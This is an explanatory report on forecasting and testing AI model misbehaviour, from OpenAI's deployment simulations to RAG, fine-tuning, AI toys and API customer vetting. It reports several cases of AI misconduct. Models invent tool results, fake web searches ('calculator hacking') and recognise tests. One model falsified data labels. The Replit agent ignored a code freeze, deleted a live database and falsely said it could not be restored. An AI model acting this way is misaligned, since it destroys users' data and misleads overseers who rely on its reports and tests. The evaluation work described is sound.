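The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or promising to keep working in the background. A version of GPT-5 graded the replies, so every rate in the study is the share of replies that model flagged.

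### How the forecasts compared with real ChatGPT use

The researchers used OpenAI's usual safety tests as one baseline for judging deployment simulation. These tests consist of difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and OpenAI reports the results in its system cards, the documents on testing and risk that it publishes with new models. The researchers compared how well the two methods predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

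These percentages come from 13 cases over three releases, with simulation right in 12 and the usual tests in 7. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any test, so the results did not indicate a direction. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

Simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. The next table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the real rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2, in flagged replies per 100,000.

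| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

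The first row is a clear success, because the simulation predicted the tripling of the rate almost exactly. The worst failure is in the last row, which covers calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

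Across all 20 categories, the simulation forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Simulation came closer in 11 categories. These included 8 of the 11 where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

The results for large changes, including the 92%, are therefore less useful to a provider than they look. Before release, the provider doesn't know which rates will change, so it can't tell whether a large predicted change is real or an error in the simulation. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors raise this doubt.

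The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and these did not clearly beat either standard of comparison. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. The new forecasts beat the usual tests. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected a mistake that had made the usual tests look worse than they were. The correction raised the probability of so large an advantage arising by chance from 0.6% to 4.7%, and the researchers no longer treat the result as confirmation.

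To find out where the errors came from, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The requests were then the right ones, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment, which caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the software it used to generate replies differed too much from the software that serves ChatGPT users, and says it has since dealt with this problem.

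Real use also changes over time. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings.

Deployment simulation can reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for, which a fixed list of tests cannot do. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, but the new model could produce it in simulation even if the old conversations did not contain it. The team later ran its audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found that it would have caught the behaviour before release. This result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

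OpenAI does not expect the method, as the company has used it, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Tests aimed directly at rare failures are therefore still necessary.

The company has used the method in several releases. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. By July the simulation had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The company forecast that with the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, which it judged acceptable.

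By then, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its April forecasts with GPT-5.5's behavior in real use. That comparison is the method's final step, and it makes the method more trustworthy than an ordinary test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave better in the test. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. The OpenAI team used three measures to compare real conversations, simulated ones and ordinary tests.

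In the first, GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and judged whether each came from a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of ordinary tests. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, often gave the tests away. The real conversations it mislabeled mostly involved homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

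A transcript reader's suspicion is only indirect evidence of what a model suspects while answering. The other two measures were based on the model's reasoning. In 0.018% of real conversations, the model wrote that it was being tested, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of tests designed to detect misaligned behaviour. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of those tests. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

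This supports testing with real conversations, especially as newer models detect ordinary tests so often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. In one task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo had three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

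### Why the results do not cover API customers

The main study excluded all traffic from the API, ChatGPT Enterprise (which companies buy for their staff) and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). It also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The 92%, the median error of 1.5 times and the similar rates of suspected tests are therefore evidence only about the remaining ChatGPT conversations, not about products that customers build on the API.

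The study did not measure how well simulation works for those products. It might work just as well for some of them, but there are reasons to expect larger errors. The biggest errors in the ChatGPT study came from an imperfect copy of OpenAI's own product. On the API, each customer has its own system prompt, and perhaps a fine-tuned model, a private database and tools that the provider has never run. To replay the hospital firm's requests faithfully, the provider would have to imitate the software that looks up a patient's notes.

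Requests through an API may also shift more. Most ChatGPT users keep doing similar things with the same product from one release to the next, which probably helped the forecasts. An API customer, however, can launch a product for a new trade in a week, and the provider then has no earlier conversations to replay. The team also cautions that its results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

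A forecast for the average conversation would not be enough for an API, because a behaviour that occurs in 0.02% of replies overall could be nearly absent from most products and common in one. The provider would need a separate forecast for each type of product, and the sample for a small product might contain only a few hundred conversations.

### The separate test on OpenAI's own coding agents

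An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools. A coding agent may open files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on things outside the conversation. A test often can't recreate all of those things. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

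OpenAI therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. To simulate GPT-5.5, the team used roughly 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex running on GPT-5.4. The model that imitated the tools had a record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

To check the realism, a language model compared the real ending of a task with a simulated one and judged which was real. Without these aids, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. A better judge might still notice differences that this model missed.

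Two other comparisons are better evidence of how accurate forecasts are. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in real use. A later simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 would. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model.

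OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 tasks. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's runs for behaviour of that severity or worse, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic is rough because several models produced it. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of reasoning about grading and monitoring in real and simulated tasks, and Astra still did better than Sol when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. Even so, the close match found for GPT-5.2 on ChatGPT conversations may not hold for newer models working as agents.

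These experiments answer the technical objection that nobody can replay a conversation in which the model uses tools, but they add little evidence about customers' products. The users were OpenAI's employees, and the team chose tasks for which it had the complete code. An API customer's agent might issue refunds or change hospital appointments in systems that OpenAI has no copy of. In its system cards, OpenAI treats the results as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety outside it.

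### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, collected from users who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations, had recent OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real ChatGPT use.

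Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data, but not by much. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. On WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as in real use, although people had written those conversations more than a year before the model existed.

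This is the best available hint of what happens when test requests come from outside the product. The loss of accuracy was moderate for ordinary chat but much worse for six categories most closely related to agents, such as misstating tool results or claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors there at about 37 times those in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably dominate that figure, since the average error they report for all the misalignment categories together is only 3.6. WildChat contains few long tasks with tools, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages. Many API products differ from WildChat more than ChatGPT does.

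Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether the model meant to mislead. Without it, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

The method can also be used across companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models through four companies' APIs, and an OpenAI model judged the replies. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. The researchers warn that their judge may favour OpenAI's models, and that both rankings may mainly reflect common, minor faults. They also had no private data from the other companies, so they could not check whether the rates for those models matched real use.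 The test also did not run the models inside customers' products.

### Could customers test on their own traffic?

A customer business has much of what both OpenAI and outside researchers lack, including its own system prompt and tools and possibly a record of its end users' requests. OpenAI's studies did not test whether customers could use deployment simulation, but the method does not require the tester to be the provider. Once a new model is available on the API, the hospital firm could give it last month's doctors' notes, have it draft the letters again without sending them, and count the dangerous errors.

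The firm should also run the old model on the same notes. OpenAI compares two simulations this way when it looks for changes between models, because a flaw in the simulation is then likely to affect both results. If the new model's letters contained twice as many wrong doses as the old model's, the firm would have a good reason not to switch, even if it distrusted both absolute figures.

Sample size would limit what a small firm could learn. If it replayed 10,000 independent requests and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, or 300 errors in a million letters. The firm would also need permission to reuse patients' data and a reliable way to grade letters, which might mean paying doctors to read some of them. Testing an agent that books appointments or moves money would also require simulated tools, which a company with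 two programmers may not manage to build.

Customers who test a new model by replaying their own past requests would usually do so too late to affect the provider's decision to release it. A provider could give customers early access and ask them to return only the number of requests they replayed and the number of failures of each kind. It would then have some evidence about API products without reading the conversations. Large customers with staff to spare would probably supply most of the results, and the provider would learn least about small or newly launched products.

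## How do businesses that build on the API change the risk?

A provider tests its model, but end users interact with a product that another company has built around it. The hospital firm adds a system prompt, a store of patients' notes and a screen on which doctors edit the draft. It could also fine-tune the model on old letters, or let it send finished letters by itself. Each of these choices can raise or lower how often the model fails (p in the sum for expected harm), how much harm a failure does (h), or both.

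### Instructions and documents

A model receives the system prompt, any supplied documents and the end user's message as one long text, and its output depends on all of it. The same model can therefore refuse a question in one product and answer it in another. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt 100,000 times for this reason when they forecast rare behaviour. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which small changes to a system prompt, or to its length, weakened a model's safety. Many businesses also give the model a persona, such as a patient tutor or a cheerful bear, which moves it further from the plain assistant that the provider tested.

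With retrieval, the product's software searches a collection of documents for passages related to an end user's question, gives the model the best few and tells it to answer from them. Businesses like this method because the model invents fewer facts and can use recent or private information without new training. One might also expect a well-chosen collection to make the model safer.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested that expectation in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). They asked eleven models 5,592 questions that a model should refuse, first without documents and then with five paragraphs that a search program had picked from English Wikipedia. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. The share of unsafe answers rose markedly for eight of the eleven models when the paragraphs were added. The table gives the share for five of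 them, separating cases where the retrieved paragraphs were harmless from those where at least one contained harmful information.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B (Meta) | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
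| Gemma-7B (Google) | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful documents had the largest effect, but the search returned them for only 5.3% of questions. Most of the increase in unsafe answers came from harmless documents. With retrieval, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of all questions, and more than four-fifths of those answers followed harmless documents. Retrieval also increased the number of risk categories in which the model gave unsafe answers from 7 to all 16.

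An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes turned harmless information to a harmful purpose. For example, it used a text about police tracking cars by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added its own knowledge, although it was instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that safety training mostly covers direct questions, so a request to summarise sources triggers fewer refusals.

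The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documents, because the instruction changed too. The models are also old now, and the effect varied greatly between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed with harmless documents. Gemma-7B also seemed little affected by retrieval, but this was partly because it was bad at the task. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

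In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by asking five open-weight models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They tested four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the documents included the answer. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, harm stayed near the no-document level or fell for three models, rose slightly for Phi-4 and rose more for Qwen-2.5. Unrelated documents produced the least harm in every model, so longer input alone does not explain the increase in harm.

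The 2025 finding about harmless documents therefore holds for only some models. Documents that contain the answer to a harmful question pose a more general danger, which doesn't require an attacker, since ordinary encyclopaedia articles were enough. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6% of harmful questions correctly without such a document and 41% with one.

A refusal can mislead a tester. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model that declines to help from one that merely cannot find the answer in the company's documents. In the second case, the model could give a harmful reply to the same request after the next update to those documents.

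Both studies concern models less capable than the ones providers now sell. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because sending such questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. A business with an API account could ask its provider for permission to run a similar test on its own collection, with and without retrieval.

Results for the model alone can also exaggerate a danger. An and colleagues found that most attack prompts optimised for Llama-3-8B without documents stopped working when retrieval added documents. Attacks designed for use with retrieval worked better, but they also became less effective when the search returned different passages.

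These are laboratory results. To trace a real incident to a persona or a retrieved passage, an investigator would need the full text the model received, which companies seldom publish.

### Fine-tuning

Unlike a system prompt, which changes the model's input, fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce refusals, so a business can alter behaviour that its training examples never mention. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) lists "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of something a model had learned, among the critical risks.

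In the best-known finding, from 2023, Qi and colleagues, whose work Goh and colleagues summarise, showed that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety behaviour even if nobody intends it. A hospital firm that trained a model on ordinary letters would have no obvious reason to check afterwards whether it still refused harmful requests. But providers have replaced the models of 2023 several times since, so we can't tell from that result how large the effect would be on a current model, and a business has to measure it on its own version.

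A safety result for one model may not apply to another that someone trained from the same family. In An and colleagues' tests without documents, Zephyr, a model fine-tuned from one of Mistral's, gave unsafe answers to 38.5% of the harmful questions, while two of Mistral's own chat models did so for 8.7% and 20.5%. These figures don't isolate the effect of harmless training data, because the models differ in other ways and An and colleagues describe Zephyr as having its alignment removed.

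Models fine-tuned from other models are also common outside commercial APIs. Ma and colleagues traced 2,275 chains of fine-tuning on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. In each chain, one model derives from another and may have descendants of its own. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the provider normally runs the customer's version on the provider's computers, so either company could test it.

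A simple test is to send the original and fine-tuned models the same requests, all of which they should refuse. Suppose the original answers 3 out of 1,000 and the fine-tuned model answers 30. A difference that large would almost never occur by chance, but the firm's ordinary quality checks would miss it, because doctors who want a letter drafted don't send such requests. If an incident resulted, outsiders would find it hard to recognise the cause, since they usually can't tell whether a product runs on a fine-tuned model.

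### Tools and authority

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, explain why giving a model tools changes the risk. A model that only writes text can mislead the person who reads it. If a business connects the model to files, e-mail or a database, an error in the text can take effect outside the conversation. The model writes a command, the business's software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. A command to delete a table of data, harmless as text in a chat window, destroys the data if the software has permission to run it.

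Tools raise h even if p stays the same. Long tasks also offer more chances to fail. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error, a 200-step task has an 18% chance of at least one error.

In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks, the grader flagged seriously unwelcome conduct in about one in 1,600 of GPT-6 Astra's runs. How much harm such a run could do depends on what the agent can access, and on an API the customer business decides that.

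The best-known case involved Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application and had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. The agent ran database commands anyway and deleted a live database with thousands of entries, as Tom's Hardware reported. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. According to a blog post by Vanlightly, he tried the restore function anyway and got the data back.

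The technology news site The Stack reports that the Replit assistant Lemkin used ran on a combination of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but does not say which one issued the command. Anthropic was the provider, Replit the customer business and Lemkin the end user.

Press coverage emphasized the agent's statements that it had "panicked" and had made a catastrophic error of judgment. A language model generates such statements the same way it generates any others, and they are no better evidence of the cause than its false claim about the backup. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin later said he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known what he had since learned.

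Lemkin discovered the failure himself, in live use. A test of the model alone could have shown whether it sometimes ignores an order to change nothing, especially late in a long session, but would have missed the data loss, which depended on Replit giving the agent access to live data during development. To catch the problem beforehand, Replit would have needed a test copy of its whole product, with a dummy database in place of the live one. A tester would declare a freeze, give the agent a long series of tasks, compare the database before and after, and check any advice about recovery against the manual. Outsiders cannot repeat the original session exactly because Lemkin did not post all his prompts.

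California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and it promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. The separation limits the damage even if the model still ignores a freeze on changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that one session in 100,000 ends in a wrongful deletion. If a lost live database costs $20,000, the expected harm is 20 cents a session. If the agent can destroy only a test copy that costs $20 to replace, the expected harm falls to 0.02 cents. Without the separation, the model's provider would have to make wrongful deletions a thousand times rarer to achieve the same reduction.

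The damage in this case was modest. According to The Stack, "production" is a grand word for a project that Lemkin had put together quickly to try out the service. Vanlightly also describes a case from the same period in which Gemini CLI, Google's own agent, deleted files belonging to a user who was experimenting with it. Model developers can therefore give agents too much authority, just as outside businesses can, although an open API lets many more companies do so.

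### A new audience

A change of audience can turn an acceptable answer into a failure. An adult who asks about sexual practices may reasonably expect an explanation, but if a business builds the same model into a stuffed animal for children, the same explanation is a serious fault.

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, examines toys built on language models. It points out that OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT for children under 13 but lets other companies use its models in children's products if they follow its rules on protecting minors. Toymakers also do not always make clear what ages their toys are for. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, found toys labelled for ages 13 and over that were advertised with children aged three to eight.

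The PIRG researchers bought four toys. One could not hold an internet connection. The other three handled sensitive questions quite differently. (The toy called Grok has nothing to do with xAI's model of that name.)

| Toy | Stated ages | Questions about dangerous objects at home | Mature topics in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, from Curio | 3–12 | Avoided most; told testers where to find plastic bags | Kept clear limits |
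| Miko 3, from Miko | 5–10 | Avoided most; told testers where to find plastic bags and matches | Remembered too little for a long conversation |
| Kumma, from FoloToy | None given | Told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sexual topics in detail |

Kumma is a teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o unless the buyer chose another model on a web page. When researchers tested it in short exchanges, it usually offered a little information about a mature topic and then tried to change the subject. In conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour, it explained sexual practices at length and introduced others that the tester had not mentioned, including role play between teachers and students. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer.

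The tests show what the toy could say, but they are much weaker evidence of what children heard from it, because adults conducted the conversations and introduced the first sexual topic. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, though they note that children may pick up odd words.

Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when it was running a different model, Mistral Large. FoloToy let buyers switch models, so a safety test of the default model would not have covered the others.

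PIRG published its findings on 13 November. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that OpenAI soon suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, and that FoloToy stopped selling all its toys while it carried out a safety audit. The bear was back on sale before the end of the month, after what the company called a full week of review.

Reports differ on which model the teddy bear used when it went back on sale. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the toy's web page listed two versions of GPT-5.1 among the choices, though neither OpenAI nor the toymaker, FoloToy, confirmed that access had been restored. *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, an AFP report carried by eNCA, says that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese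 company ByteDance. Both could be right, since buyers had a choice of models.

*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that by 12 December PIRG had retested Kumma and found that it no longer gave lessons on matches or sexual kinks. The retest results are not enough to tell which remedy worked, because FoloToy says it strengthened its filters and rules, and the model had apparently changed as well.

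Outside testers found these failures by using the finished toy. Testing GPT-4o alone could have revealed that it will discuss sex after a long conversation that leads up to it gradually, but a tester with adult users in mind might have scored that as a pass. FoloToy would have needed to test the bear's actual instructions with each model on offer, using long spoken conversations based on how young children talk and reviewers who know what suits a given age.

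The speech recognition in Miko 3, a toy, sometimes misheard the toy's name as "CS GO", short for a shooting game meant for players of 17 and over. The toy then talked about the game, even with the user's age set to five. The language model had replied sensibly to the wrong words, so no test of the model alone could have caught the problem.

### How a customer business can lower the risk

At least three of the four toys seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's models, yet Curio's and Miko's toys avoided most of the subjects that Kumma discussed. The comparison is loose because neither Curio nor Miko disclosed exactly which model produced the answers, but it suggests that a toymaker's own choices greatly affect the risk. Miko 3 retained little of what a tester had just told it, which made it less engaging but also kept conversations from drifting towards forbidden subjects.

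Customer businesses often know things about their product that a provider cannot. Goh and colleagues give the example of an aerospace supplier, which may worry little about hateful language but a lot about wrong technical figures. The priorities are reversed for a companion chatbot. A shop's refund assistant may have to decline any conversation about self-harm, even if the model's reply would be kind and medically sound. A provider would struggle to set one rule for all three, but each business can restrict what its own product does.

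A business can also combine several checks. Suppose the hospital firm's model puts a wrong dose in one letter out of 1,000. A program that compares each dose with the patient's record stops 80% of these errors, and doctors catch 90% of the rest. One letter in 50,000 then reaches a patient with a wrong dose. This assumes that doctors do equally well on the errors the program misses, but those may be harder to spot because they look plausible. If doctors catch only half of them, the rate is one in 10,000, which is still a tenth of the rate for the model alone.

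A business can also reduce risk through its choice of model. In An and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave far fewer unsafe answers with harmless documents than GPT-4o gave with no documents. A business that compares models inside its own product can find such differences before it signs a contract.

These checks help only if the business includes them. OpenAI told PIRG that it gives companies tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether companies had to use them. A later PIRG report, which Futurism covered, suggests that leading providers do little to police what paying customers build.

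### Testing the finished product

Goh and colleagues at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, offer a practical framework for addressing the gap between model and product. A team first lists the harms that matter for its own application. GovTech chose undesirable content, specialised advice and political content, which it included because the public expects the civil service to be neutral. The team then skips tests that don't fit its product, so a chatbot that teaches biology is not penalised for answering medical questions.

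The team then writes prompts for each risk and sends them to the complete application through a single interface. Goh and colleagues call this a black-box test. The testers see the inputs and outputs, while the system prompt, retrieval and filters operate as they would for a real user. A language model or a simpler program labels each reply as acceptable or not, and Goh and colleagues advise teams to compare those labels with human judgments. The safety score is the share of prompts that received a safe reply.

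GovTech tested two chatbots before releasing them to the public. It wrote 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates to them to produce another 33,600. Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them, but their account of the pilot gives no scores for this improvement.

The tests are less informative than the number of prompts suggests. If an application passed all 1,600 basic prompts, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one in 530 on its failure rate for prompts of that kind. If it passed all 33,600 attack prompts, and these were independent, the bound would be one in 11,200. But there are 21 attack versions of each basic prompt, and if these always passed or failed together, the larger set would give no tighter a bound than the smaller one. Neither bound would apply to ordinary conversations, because the prompts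 were meant to provoke failures.

Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk. They add that a poor score need not rule out release, since a login requirement or an on-screen warning can make abuse less likely. The score also does not measure usefulness, so an application that refused everything would score 100%.

The pilot's design would have caught only some of the failures described above. It would have been well suited to catching Kumma's advice on finding knives, which the toy gave in reply to a direct question. It would have been less suited to the sexual conversations, which developed over at least ten minutes, because Goh and colleagues leave exchanges of several turns to future extensions. It would have been even less suited to Replit's case, because it evaluated written replies and the damage came from a command. A judge that reads only text could see a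 polite final message and miss that the database was gone, so testing an agent requires inspecting the systems it acted on.

The paper also cautions that application tests, which are meant to complement the model provider's own tests, could shift the burden of evaluation away from the provider. A toymaker with a small staff can test its bear's responses, but it is poorly placed to find a rare defect in GPT-4o.

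### Why incidents give no failure rate

Both incidents became public in unusual ways. Lemkin was posting about his project online day by day, and PIRG bought toys to test. If the same deletion had happened to someone who did not post about it, or the same conversation had taken place in a child's bedroom, there might be no record of either.

The public normally can't calculate a failure rate for products built on an API, because it knows neither the number of failures nor the number of uses. Ma and colleagues looked for risks in 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. They found no standard public record, so they searched users' online discussions for keywords such as "toxicity" and "misuse" and found 50 reported issues. These reports don't establish what share of the applications failed, because several may concern the same application, most users never write one, and the total number of uses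 is unknown.

PIRG's sample has the same problem on a smaller scale. One of the three working toys discussed sexual topics in detail. Even if those three were a random sample of all AI toys, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 91%. There is also no good count of AI toys in use. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) cites a survey of 1,004 parents of young children in which 49% had bought such toys or were considering it, which combines owners with people who may never buy one.

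Misclassified incidents make the counts still less reliable. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, classifies the Kumma case as direct harm to children's health and safety. It also attributes the instructions for lighting matches to GPT-4o. PIRG reports that adult researchers ran the tests and that the toy gave those instructions when using Mistral's model. Someone comparing providers from this entry would blame OpenAI for the output of Mistral's model, and a count of injured children would include a case with no documented injuries. The OECD states that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

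One well-documented incident can show that a failure is possible and which control was missing, as the deletion did for Replit. To estimate how often the failure happens, someone also has to count the sessions that went well. Replit could count them for its own agent, because it runs the sessions and holds the databases. Anthropic would have to infer a deletion from the text passing through its API, and in this case that text included a false statement about whether the data could be restored.

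## What does the provider know about its API customers?

Until March 2023, OpenAI reviewed what a business had built on its API before the product could launch. For almost a year and a half after the API opened, a business also had to join a waiting list for access. OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, citing progress with its safeguards, and developers in supported countries could then sign up and start experimenting immediately (OpenAI, 2021).

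OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* says improved automated monitoring allowed the company to drop the review. The company also said it had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that the review prevented little harm. Suppose reviewers approve 98 products out of 100, and each of the two they refuse would have caused 100 times as much harm as an average approved one. Refusing those two prevents about two-thirds of the harm that all 100 would have caused. The approval rate also leaves out businesses that never applied because they expected a refusal.

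Reviewing products takes far less work than reviewing outputs. One person spending two hours on each of 10,000 products would need about eleven years of full-time work, while those products might send billions of calls. But a reviewer sees a product at one moment, and the customer can rewrite the system prompt the next day. Someone reviewing Kumma, the talking teddy bear, would have learned immediately that it was for children, but might not have talked to it long enough to notice its failures.

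### Signing up as a toymaker

In March 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that had tested Kumma, published a test of what providers now ask new customers. The group signed up with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that it used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc."

Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that four of the five companies asked no substantive questions about the product and wanted little more than contact and payment details. Anthropic was the exception, because it asked what the testers planned to do with its models and whether minors would use the product. PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

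One sign-up per company is enough to show that a self-described toy business could get access without explaining its plans. It is much weaker evidence about whether a provider would notice the product later, because a simulated bear with a few test conversations would give a monitoring system little to detect. A provider might still notice a real toy once thousands of children were using it.

R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who plans to make a product for children. One extra question on the sign-up form would produce most of that list, though a toymaker could falsely tell Anthropic that its product was for adults. Even so, an honest answer would let the provider send the right rules and check the product early, and a false one would give it a clear reason to close the account.

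Providers' age rules differ. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18. Unlike OpenAI, Google forbids customers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini. If Google does not ask new customers what they are making, it can enforce that ban only after someone notices the toy.

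### What the calls reveal

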